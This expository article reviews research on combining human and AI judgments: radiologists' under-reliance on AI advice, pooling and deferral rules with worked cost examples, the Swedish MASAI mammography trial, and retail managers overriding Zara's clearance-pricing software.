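The radiologists mostly erred by trusting the AI too little. In 284 readings the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, and the radiologist switched to the AI's answer in only 46 of them (16%). In another 223 readings the radiologist was right and the AI was wrong, and the radiologist kept the right answer in 202 (91%). If the radiologists had switched to the AI's correct answer 93 times instead of 46, and nothing else had changed, their final decisions would have been more accurate than the AI's.

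### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues counted the patterns in seven clinical studies, including this one. The last three columns below follow from their counts.

| Study | Person | AI | Final | AI's correct answer accepted | Own correct answer kept | 101 against 010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 16% | 91% | 202 < 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 41% | 86% | 71 < 102 |
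| Endoscopy, bleeding | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 37% | 85% | 410 < 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 34% | 85% | 336 < 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 34% | 78% | 494 > 345 |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 81% | 90% | 45 > 9 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 77% | 64% | 954 > 251 |

The last three studies showed synergy and the first four did not. Algorithmic correction held in all seven, so synergy depended on human correction. The split also matches the 2024 meta-analysis, since the AI was better than the doctors in the four studies without synergy and slightly worse in the three with it. The exact figures deserve some caution because the counts for the MRI, ECG and X-ray studies add up to more readings than the stated numbers of doctors and cases would produce (1,548 instead of 1,440 for the MRI study).

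Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that the doctors in the four failures relied on the AI too little. The doctors kept 85–91% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but accepted at most 41% of the AI's correct answers when they were wrong themselves. The researchers instead call the failures a "dominance trap", suggesting that a strong AI can make people so reliant on it that they stop correcting its errors.

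A strong AI makes synergy harder even if people's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree in 120 cases, and the AI is right in 100 of them and the doctor in the other 20. The doctor accepts 60 of the AI's 100 correct answers and keeps 18 of her own 20. This meets a common definition of "appropriate reliance", which requires people to accept correct advice more often than they reject it and to reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. But she does worse than the AI alone, because she rejected 40 correct answers to catch 18 errors. A better AI makes fewer errors, so a person has to be more selective about overruling it.

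The ulcerative colitis study, by contrast, found synergy even though the doctors accepted only about a third of the AI's correct answers, which does not meet the same definition. When the doctors and the AI disagreed, the doctors were right more often, so keeping their own answers did less harm.

The X-ray study shows why Theorem 4 is useful. In 16 of 288 readings, the doctor's first judgment and the AI were both right but the final decision was wrong. In only 10 readings were both wrong and the final decision right, so rejecting shared answers lost a net 6 correct readings. The doctors' corrections gained 36 readings and the AI's gained 33, far more than the 6 lost.

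### The colorectal endoscopy study

Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. The other two, on spinal X-rays and colorectal endoscopy, used real systems, and in both, the doctors accepted about four-fifths of the AI's correct answers. Seven studies are too few to establish why, but the colorectal study suggests a possible reason.

Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, asked 21 endoscopists to diagnose 504 lesions from videos of real colonoscopies, once without AI advice and once with it. As the camera moved, the AI's label for a lesion could stay the same, change, or be replaced by a message that it had no prediction. The endoscopists used this behavior to infer how confident the AI was, although it wasn't designed to show confidence. The AI was right 91% of the time when it seemed very confident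 to them and 67% of the time when it seemed very unconfident. Endoscopists who had first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in 89% of cases when it seemed very confident and in 28% when it seemed very unconfident.

Participants' own confidence was also informative, and they were more likely to keep an answer they had felt sure of. Reverberi and colleagues compare taking the AI's advice to taking advice from a colleague whose hesitation is audible. They argue that a clear sign of how reliable the AI is in each case may matter more than an explanation of how it reached its answer.

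In an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants received advice from AI systems that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one, which is 50% if confidence is uninformative. When this measure was higher, participants were more likely to achieve synergy, meaning they were more accurate with the advice than either they or the AI were alone. Each rise of 10 percentage points in the measure added about 2 points to their accuracy relative to the better of the two.

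The synergy in the colorectal study depends partly on how the AI is scored. The endoscopists were right 76.8% of the time alone and 80.2% with AI. Campagner and colleagues put the AI's own accuracy at 72.9%, counting an output as an error if an endoscopist found it uncertain or did not notice it. About half of the errors counted this way were cases in which the AI gave the endoscopist no clear diagnosis. If an algorithm interprets the AI's output instead, and uncertain outputs still count as errors, the AI's accuracy is 79.3% and the team's advantage over the AI alone almost disappears. Leaving out the uncertain cases raises the AI's accuracy to about 85%, but that figure covers a smaller and probably easier set of lesions.

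At least two weeks passed between an endoscopist's two diagnoses of the same lesion. Doctors do not always give the same answer twice, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. This could help explain the 245 readings in which the endoscopist and the AI were both wrong but the final decision was right.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It appears as reliance pattern 100, in which a person gives up a right answer for a wrong one. Knowable Magazine distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, which in radiology means trusting the software when it misses something, such as bleeding in the brain.

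Automation bias can be strong even in a single decision. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment with manipulated cases, in which the least experienced radiologists showed automation bias 41.7% of the time and the most experienced 30.0%. When the AI came with a heatmap, the rate among the least experienced fell to 20.0%, and the most experienced still made a biased decision in about one in six manipulated cases.

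These rates describe only the cases chosen to mislead. The harm in practice also depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often people reject it when it is right. The colorectal endoscopists achieved synergy even though they gave up 36% of their correct answers when they disagreed with the AI, the highest rate of the seven studies. The MRI radiologists gave up only 9% but did not achieve synergy. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, a study of radiologists and novices, found that rejecting correct AI advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice.

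People outside medicine also tend to keep their own answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined 10 datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that included detecting skin cancer, fake videos and fake reviews, and predicting rearrest. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. In some of the experiments, people had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them more attached to their own.

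Berger and colleagues separate two reasons why people use advice poorly. People may have trouble telling right advice from wrong (discrimination), or they may be too inclined to accept or reject advice in general. The remedy depends on the reason. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people 51%, so people would have done much better by accepting more advice. At judging the sentiment of book reviews, people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%, and people were already close to neutral about accepting advice. To improve much further, they would have needed to tell good advice from bad more reliably, which is harder to teach than a habit of accepting or rejecting it.

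According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading. The two were not independent, since both came partly from the same image. If a shadow on a scan misleads both the doctor and the software, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

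### Pooling independent judgments

If an organisation collects the two judgments separately and combines them with a fixed rule, nobody has to decide how far to trust the AI. Pooling judgments this way often succeeds in cases where giving the person the AI's advice fails, but it needs more information than two yes-or-no answers and two accuracy rates. In a weighted vote between one person and one AI, the party with the larger weight wins every disagreement, so the result is the same as using that party alone. Campagner and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that synergy is generally impossible for rules that consider only the parties' overall accuracy.

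**Confidence** is one source of extra information. Suppose a lesion is equally likely to be benign or malignant. A doctor judges it malignant, and judgments she makes with this much confidence are right 70% of the time. The AI classifies it as benign, with a confidence level at which it is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the odds multiply. The doctor's judgment gives odds of 7 to 3 in favour of malignancy and the AI's gives 1 to 9, so together they give 7 to 27, or a 21% chance that the lesion is malignant. The combined judgment is therefore benign, matching the AI's. If the doctor had a higher level of confidence, at which she is right 95% of the time, the combined odds would be 19 to 9, or a 68% chance of malignancy, and the combined judgment would match hers.

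Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, developed a model on similar principles that allows for the different ways people and machines express confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts this approach and estimates from past cases how strongly human and machine judgments correlate. Estimating the correlation addresses the radiologists' mistake, because a second opinion that largely repeats the first should change the odds less than an independent one.

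A second person can settle disagreements between a person and an AI. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer is used. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the majority answer is used. The procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

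The disagreements are again the reason. By the averages Berger and colleagues report, the person and the AI would disagree in about 340 of 1,000 typical cases.

| Disagreements in 1,000 cases | Number | Right with AI advice | Right with a second person | Right if the AI always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 210 | 71 | 149 | 210 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 130 | 104 | 61 | 0 |
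| Total | 340 | 175 | 210 | 210 |

The second person agrees with the AI's correct answers far more often than people accept them when they are offered as advice, because she has no earlier answer to defend. But she also agrees with the AI in 53% of the cases where it is wrong and the first person is right. This suggests that people and the AI make correlated errors, meaning that they get the same cases wrong more often than chance would predict.

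The last column of the table shows that, on these rough averages, the procedure is only about as accurate as always using the AI's answer, so it mostly recovers the accuracy people lose by rejecting good advice. But the results varied by task. The confirmation tree did even better than people with advice on tasks where they already beat the AI, and it narrowed the gap on tasks where they fell short.

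The procedure also needs more human work, since a second person had to judge between 22% of cases (book reviews) and 49% (hotel reviews). Berger and colleagues suggest reserving scarce experts for this role. They simulated the procedure by pairing up people from existing experiments, so their results don't show how it would work in a clinic. The procedure depends on people having some skill at the task. The tree beat advice that came with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It clearly lost three, all on hotel reviews, where a second person did little better than chance.

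Pooling human and AI judgments is easier when a question has many possible answers. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models on 2,133 written medical cases. Each physician or model gave a ranked list of diagnoses. The first diagnosis on a list earned one point, the second earned half a point, the third earned a third of a point, and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight based on how accurate that physician or model had been on other cases, then ranked the diagnoses by total points.

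One physician plus one model did better than either alone, even though most of the models were better than the average physician. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34–54% of cases, depending on the model. Physicians listed it in 30–38% of the cases a model missed, most often in first place. When both were wrong, they seldom made the same mistake. Because there are tens of thousands of possible disorders, wrong answers are spread across many diagnoses, so the correct one accumulates more points when the lists are combined. Two language models were much more likely to give the same wrong answer, so adding a second model is a poor substitute for adding a physician.

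The five models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now well out of date. Adding a physician helped the best of them least, so it may help current models even less, unless their remaining errors differ even more from those of physicians. Zöller and colleagues also regard the gains they found as an upper bound for clinical practice, because the platform's editors may have chosen cases for their educational value and left out many common, simple ones.

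### Feedback and explanations

Pooling does not suit every decision. When a person has to weigh the AI's advice herself, she needs some way to learn when it is right, which most experiments have not provided. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical experiment, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no outcome feedback, meaning that they did not learn the correct answer after judging a case. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback.

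| Conditions | Comparisons | Synergy (Hedges' g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The differences are large enough to matter, but the result is tentative. Both estimates with feedback are compatible with no synergy, and the more promising one is based on 24 comparisons. None of the papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have had more synergy for other reasons. However, the direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues accounted, one at a time, for the other factors in the original meta-analysis.

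A plausible reason for the pattern is that explanations can make wrong advice more convincing as easily as right advice. People who find out the correct answers can learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany the AI's mistakes. Without the answers, explanations may only make people accept more of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong. This would also reconcile the result with *AutoAnalysis*, in which explanations were associated with greater augmentation, because a person who accepts more advice from a stronger AI does better than they would alone, even if they don't beat the AI.

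Feedback can help only if there is something to learn. Berger and colleagues analysed three experiments that recorded every judgment and found that participants gradually learned to follow an AI that outperformed them, but only where the task offered informative signals about when to do so. Such learning is harder in many workplaces than in a laboratory. An endoscopist may wait days for a laboratory report on a lesion, and a radiologist who clears a scan may never hear about the tumour she missed.

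## Sending selected cases to a person

Asking a person to judge every case is often too expensive. An organisation can instead let the AI decide most cases and pass the rest to a person under a rule called deferral. When inspecting metal parts, for example, software might approve or reject most of them and refer the doubtful ones to an inspector.

### The deferral rule

For each part, the system:

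1. estimates the chance that its own verdict is wrong,
2. estimates the chance that the inspector's verdict would be wrong,
3. adds the cost of a review to the expected cost of the inspector's errors, and
4. refers the part if that total is lower than the expected cost of its own errors.

Suppose an error costs €200, a review costs €5, and the inspector is wrong about 2% of parts. Referring a part then costs 5 + 0.02 × 200 = €9 on average. If the software decides, the expected cost is €200 times its chance of error. This is more than €9 when the chance of error is above 4.5%, so the software should refer any part above that threshold to the inspector.

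In general, a system should refer a case when

AI's chance of error > person's chance of error + (cost of review ÷ cost of an error).

The last term is 2.5% here, so if the inspector's error rate rose to 6% late in a shift, the cutoff would rise to 8.5%.

This version treats all errors alike. If shipping a faulty part costs €1,000 and scrapping a sound one costs €20, the factory has to weigh the two errors separately. An approval with a 3% chance of error has an expected cost of €30, while a rejection with a 30% chance of error has an expected cost of €6.

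### Why a confidence threshold is not enough

Many systems use a simpler rule and refer every case on which the AI's confidence is below a fixed level. This rule ignores how well the person would do on each case. Suppose the software has a 10% chance of error on each of two parts, so deciding either one itself has an expected cost of €20. The first has an odd stain, which the inspector judges correctly 99% of the time, so referring it has an expected cost of €7. The second may have a crack too fine for her to see reliably, and she would be wrong 9% of the time, so referring it has an expected cost of €23. The software should refer the first part and decide the second itself, although its confidence is the same for both.

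Researchers developed "learning to defer" to account for this. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick trace it to 1957 work on classifiers that could decline to answer. Madras and colleagues extended the idea in 2018 by modelling the expert who takes over, and showed that this could improve both accuracy and fairness. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag provided a training method with a mathematical guarantee that it optimises for the right objective.

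Mozannar and Sontag's method needs past cases with both the correct answer and the expert's answer. A classifier normally produces a score for each label, such as "faulty" and "sound", and they added a score for "defer". Training raises the score of the correct label in every case, but raises the "defer" score only in cases that the expert got right. In use, the system defers when "defer" has the highest score. An ideally trained system would defer whenever the expert was at least as likely as the classifier to be right, which is the rule above with a review cost of zero.

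A threshold also fails if the confidence measure is poor. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had small language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers to measure confidence. The measure was informative for mathematics problems but nearly useless for a set of medical exam questions. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, that answer was right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for a smaller one. Both models are far weaker than current leading systems, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between subjects. A factory or hospital would have to test a confidence measure on its own cases.

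A confidence measure can also stop working when conditions change. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, distinguishes between uncertainty caused by too little data and uncertainty caused by changed circumstances. The amount of available data is a reasonable measure of confidence for the first kind. But in a test on film ratings that had shifted over time, raising a count-based threshold made the remaining predictions less accurate as often as discarding predictions at random did. Measures based on recent data or on disagreement between several models did better, but didn't eliminate the problem. A factory could have the same trouble after changing its lamps, because the software might have thousands of training photos of a part but none taken in the new light.

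### When reviewers are busy

The €5 cost of a review holds only if the inspector is available immediately. If she can review 110 parts an hour, and both arrivals and review times vary randomly, then in the standard queueing model a part spends an average of 1 ÷ (110 − referrals per hour) hours waiting and being reviewed.

| Referrals per hour | Average time per part | Average number of parts waiting or under review |
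|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1.1 minutes | 1 |
| 90 | 3 minutes | 4.5 |
| 100 | 6 minutes | 10 |
| 105 | 12 minutes | 21 |
| 108 | 30 minutes | 54 |
| 109 | 1 hour | 109 |

Each review takes only about 33 seconds, and the rest is waiting. The waits grow so quickly because the inspector cannot work ahead in quiet minutes and has little spare time to clear the backlog from busy ones. At 110 referrals an hour or more, the queue grows without limit. A steadier flow of parts would shorten the waits, but she still could not keep up with more than 110 an hour.

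Each referral also delays the parts behind it. In this model, one more referral an hour adds about 1.1 hours of total delay when the load is 100 an hour, and about 27.5 hours when it is 108. If each hour of delay to a part costs €1, the full cost of a review at the lower load is about €6, which raises the cutoff for referral from 4.5% to about 5%. At the higher load, a review costs about €32 and the cutoff rises to about 18%. A higher cutoff means fewer referrals, so the factory would settle at a load somewhat below 108.

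Saketos and colleagues worked out the best policy for a similar problem, in which a language model can answer a question itself or send it to a queue of experts. The system should refer an answer when its expected accuracy falls below a threshold, and that threshold should drop as the queue grows. At first, the system doesn't know how accurate its answers are at each confidence level, and it learns only from the answers that experts check. If a few lucky results make a confidence level look reliable, the system may stop referring those answers and never discover its mistake. The researchers' algorithm avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the evidence so far, so it refers more cases until it has enough results.

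The simulation used 100,000 questions, and experts could review about a third of them. On the medical questions, a rule that treated the model's confidence as accurate led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the algorithm. On the mathematics problems, where confidence was more informative, the rule was competitive with the basic version. The simulation assumed that experts are always right, so it probably overstates the value of referring a case.

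When there are several reviewers, the system must also choose among them. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, consider people and AI models that must each handle a fixed share of the work, such as 10% for a specialist. They prove that the best policy gives each reviewer a "shadow price", which represents how scarce that reviewer's time is, subtracts it from the reviewer's expected accuracy, and sends the case to the reviewer with the highest result.

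Suppose a senior radiologist has a shadow price of 8 percentage points, which is subtracted from her accuracy when scans are assigned, and a junior radiologist has a price of zero. On a routine scan, the senior is 95% accurate and the junior 90%, so the senior scores 87 and the scan goes to the junior, who scores 90. On a rare condition, they are 90% and 70% accurate, so the scan goes to the senior, who scores 82 to the junior's 70. The senior therefore gets the cases where her advantage is largest, which are not necessarily the hardest for everyone else. Nobody knows the right prices in advance, so Wu and colleagues approximate them with a running count for each reviewer, which rises when that reviewer receives more than the agreed share of cases.

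### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

Most deferral methods treat the person's accuracy as fixed. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. A system that ignores such changes will refer too many cases to a tired reviewer and too few to a fresh one.

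Because people tire, each referral can also make later ones less useful. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, modelled a person whose accuracy improves briefly as she warms up and then declines with each case she handles. They trained a system by trial and error to assign each case to the person or the AI while keeping the person's share within set limits. The system took into account how many cases she had already handled, so it could learn to save her attention for cases that needed it.

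The researchers compared methods by averaging accuracy over every possible division of cases, from all human to all AI. On a standard set of photographs in 100 categories, their method scored 74.0 and the best existing method scored 71.0. The gap was larger when the simulated person tired quickly (72.4 against 67.4) and smaller when the simulated person stayed accurate throughout (79.6 against 78.8). On three other image sets, their method led by between 0.9 and 1.5 points.

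Mou and colleagues built a system that learns how an expert's accuracy changes over a session, rather than assuming that it falls with workload. The system also uses the result of the latest check on the expert's answers. They tested it on photographs with simulated experts, whose accuracy followed that of three people who had labelled such images. It raised overall accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points compared with a method that ignored time. A simpler version, which learned a separate deferral rule for each position in the session, did about equally well.

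Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern. When the researchers withheld all feedback on the expert's answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. If a hospital's radiologists tire predictably, it might get much of the gain just by setting a different cutoff for each hour of the day. Feedback helped more when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but still added at most about 0.6 points.

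Neither group tested its system with people working alongside it. Zhang and colleagues simulated the answers in their "real-world" fatigue test, using a curve from a 1997 study in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Mou and colleagues replayed 200 real answers from each of their three labellers and found similar gains, though one was too small to distinguish from chance. On chest X-rays, their system raised the average chance of ranking an image with a given finding above one without it from 79.2% to 83.6%. The gain could be smaller with a typical radiologist, because the researchers exaggerated the expert's drift to make the methods easier to compare.

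Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use records of an expert's mistakes to monitor individual workers. They also note that a system that rarely defers to an expert gets little evidence about her, so it may not detect that her accuracy has recovered.

### One reading or two in Swedish breast screening

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, run within the national programme at four sites in southwest Sweden, tested whether an AI score could be used to decide which examinations needed the second reading. At least one radiologist still read every examination, so the software never cleared a woman by itself.

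The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists looked at after reading the images without the marks. The researchers told the radiologists to call women in the top 1% of risk back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

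*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, an interim analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, shows how well the score separated the cases. It covers the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 306 of whom received no score.

| AI score | Readings | Examinations | Cancers found | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 1 in about 5,000 |
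| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 1 in 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 1 in 14 |

The 7% of examinations that were read twice contained 85% of the cancers found. Reading the lowest-risk group a second time would have added over 30,000 readings, in a group where the first reading had found six cancers.

The full trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. Sensitivity is the medical term for the catch rate.

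| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI support cut the number of readings by 44% and raised sensitivity without significantly increasing false alarms. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, were 12% less common, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% fewer to 18% more). This result met the researchers' goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

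The interval cancer result matters because some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, while screening found 76 more cancers with AI. Taken at face value, these figures imply that most of the additional cancers would not have appeared before the next screening. Some may have been slower-growing cancers that later screening would have found anyway. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and the AI group had no increase in the least aggressive kind of early cancer.

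The trial tested the whole arrangement, so we can't tell from it how much routing contributed by itself. Routing explains nearly all of the saved readings. The additional cancers are probably due more to the scores and marks, since removing a second reader would not be expected to find more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports different results for other arrangements, with 4% more cancers found in a trial that replaced one of two radiologists with AI and 14% more in a Korean study that gave AI support to single readers.

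The radiologists also helped to keep false alarms down by recalling only 38.9% of the women in the top risk group, despite the instruction to recall them by default. Most of the 16 radiologists were experienced, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. The trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and one reading centre. A clinic with less experienced staff or different equipment might not get the same results.

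### Confident errors and an unusual mix of cases

A deferral rule doesn't catch errors in cases where the AI's estimated chance of error is low. Suppose the inspection software judges 10,000 parts a day, with a 20% chance of error on 500 of them and a 1% chance on the other 9,500. Under the 4.5% rule, it refers the 500 to the inspector, which avoids about 100 software errors. It still makes about 95 errors on the other 9,500 parts, which nobody checks. Leaving those parts unchecked is reasonable if the 1% estimate is correct, because the inspector is wrong 2% of the time.

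But if the true rate is 6%, about 570 errors get through, and checking the referred parts would not reveal this. The factory could find out by also checking a random sample of the parts that the software kept. In a sample of 200, it would expect 2 errors if the estimate is right and 12 if the true rate is 6%.

Breast screening has a similar weakness. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had the top score of 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. The other 55% would have had only one reading under the Swedish rule. A newer version of the software does not seem to help with the cancers that radiologists miss. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers stayed at about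 45%.

A second reading would not have caught most of these interval cancers, because only about 20–30% of interval cancers look highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. The risk would be greater if no radiologist read the low-scoring examinations. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* estimates that leaving examinations with scores of 1 to 5 unread would give radiologists 54% fewer examinations to read. Those examinations included 1.6% of the cancers found at screening but 24.3% of the interval cancers. The sample contained far more cancers than normal screening does, so the 54% figure may differ in practice.

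Routing also changes what reviewers see. In the interim MASAI data, radiologists found cancer in 1 of every 14 examinations read twice and 1 of every 1,000 read once. Half of the women they recalled from the first group had cancer, compared with 8% from the second, although some recalls in the second group were for symptoms the women had reported. Lång and colleagues hoped that knowing the score would make radiologists more alert to cancer in high-risk cases and less prone to false alarms in low-risk ones. The results are consistent with this, but the researchers warn that radiologists could come to rely on the score too much.

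An unusual mix of cases also makes it harder to estimate how often the person is wrong. The inspector's 2% error rate might have been measured on ordinary parts, while the software sends her mainly stained, scratched and badly photographed ones. If she is wrong about 10% of those, the correct cutoff is 12.5%. Software that still used 4.5% would lengthen her queue with many parts that it could judge itself at lower cost.

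## Overriding AI recommendations in factories, warehouses and shops

In many warehouses and shops, the system makes a recommendation in every case, and a worker or manager can follow it or override it. This differs from a deferral rule, under which a person sees only the cases that the system refers to her.

Packing software uses the dimensions of the items in an order to work out which box wastes the least space, then shows the packer which box to use and how to fill it. A packer who takes a bigger box from the shelf has overridden the recommendation. A shop manager overrides a pricing system by typing a different price on screen from the one it suggests.

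Overrides can be very common. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) cites a consumer electronics company whose experts were overriding its inventory software more than 80% of the time a year after its introduction. It also gives examples of pricing errors that can happen when nobody checks. Software that tracked competitors' prices once set the price of a textbook at $23 million, and another mistake priced thousands of products at £0.01, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000.

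### Good and poor reasons

Whether an override is a good idea depends largely on the reason for it. The examples in this table are invented.

| Recommendation | Good reason to override | Poor reason to override |
|---|---|---|
| Use the small box | The vase needs padding that the software ignores | The packer always uses the medium box |
| Keep the coat at €50 | A rival next door is closing and selling off its coats | The manager hates to see unsold stock |
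| Order 40 crates of milk | Roadworks will close the street next week | The manager's bonus depends on full shelves, whatever the waste |
| Run job A before job B | The material for job A has not arrived | The scheduler distrusts the software after one bad week |
| Reject this board | The "defect" is dust on the lens | The inspector is behind on her quota |

Good overrides happen when the person knows a fact or constraint that the system doesn't take into account, while poor ones come from habit, distrust or a badly set target. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a study of forecasting at a large retailer, reports that managers could improve forecasts by selectively overriding the model when it had little historical data or conditions were uncertain. It also reports that their discretion could do harm when stakeholder pressure or misaligned incentives influenced them.

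The reason for an override is often hard to tell from the record. A manager who orders 60 crates instead of the recommended 40 may know about a street party or may just like a full storeroom. Patterns across many decisions are more informative. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers constantly postponed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it did not. Local knowledge could explain some of this, but the researchers point to behavioural biases.

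### Price cuts at Zara

The fashion chain Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. In each country, one manager works with a small committee to decide how far to cut the price of each category, a set of similar garments that share a price. As a rule of thumb, managers used to cut a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale, or if the cut would merge two categories. Merged categories had to stay together, so each merger left the manager with one fewer price to set.

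In 2008 Zara adopted software that recommends whichever prices should bring in the most revenue, even if some stock goes unsold. Suppose a shop has 100 coats and can sell 70 of them at €50 or all 100 at €30. The software would recommend €50, because that brings in €3,500 rather than €3,000, even though it leaves 30 coats unsold.

*Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2011) describes a controlled experiment in Zara's Belgian and Irish stores with software that recommends clearance prices. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca put the gain in clearance revenue at 5.8%. Managers could override the recommended prices. Zara expected them to follow the software because their bonuses rose with revenue, but in the winter 2010 sale they often set different prices.

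| Who set the price | Followed the recommendation | Went lower | Went higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers of countries with Zara's own stores | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Managers of franchise countries | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

A common disagreement was over whether to cut a price at all. The software's median recommended cut was zero, while the managers' median cut was 19.9%.

The overrides followed the old rule of thumb. In countries with Zara's own stores, each extra week the stock would take to sell out raised the chance of an override by 0.9 percentage points, and each extra category in a product group raised it by 2.6 points. Franchise managers also overrode more often when stock would last longer, but slightly less often when they had more prices to set, possibly because they left the more complicated problems to the software.

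Some of the overrides may still have been right. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca measured how often and how far managers departed from the recommendations, but not how much revenue each override gained or lost.

Zara then changed the display twice. In summer 2011 it began showing managers the measure that the software maximised, clearance revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have fetched at regular prices. This had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the recommendations. In summer 2012 it added each manager's score for the same product group in the same week a year earlier. Franchise managers then followed the recommendations about 9.5 percentage points more often, relative to managers of Zara's own stores. A score of 45 is hard to interpret alone, but a manager who sees that she had 50 a year earlier knows she is behind.

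The evidence for this second change is fairly good but not experimental, because Zara introduced the change everywhere at once. Adherence to the software rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed it least, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Chance would produce some of that convergence, since extreme scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, but it would not raise the average. Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013, though other things could have changed over those three years.

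### Testing whether overrides pay

A company can measure the value of overrides by allowing some and blocking others at random. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment on profits at a car spare-parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca list it among the studies that link overrides to worse outcomes, although the usual argument for allowing overrides is that merchants may have information the tool lacks.

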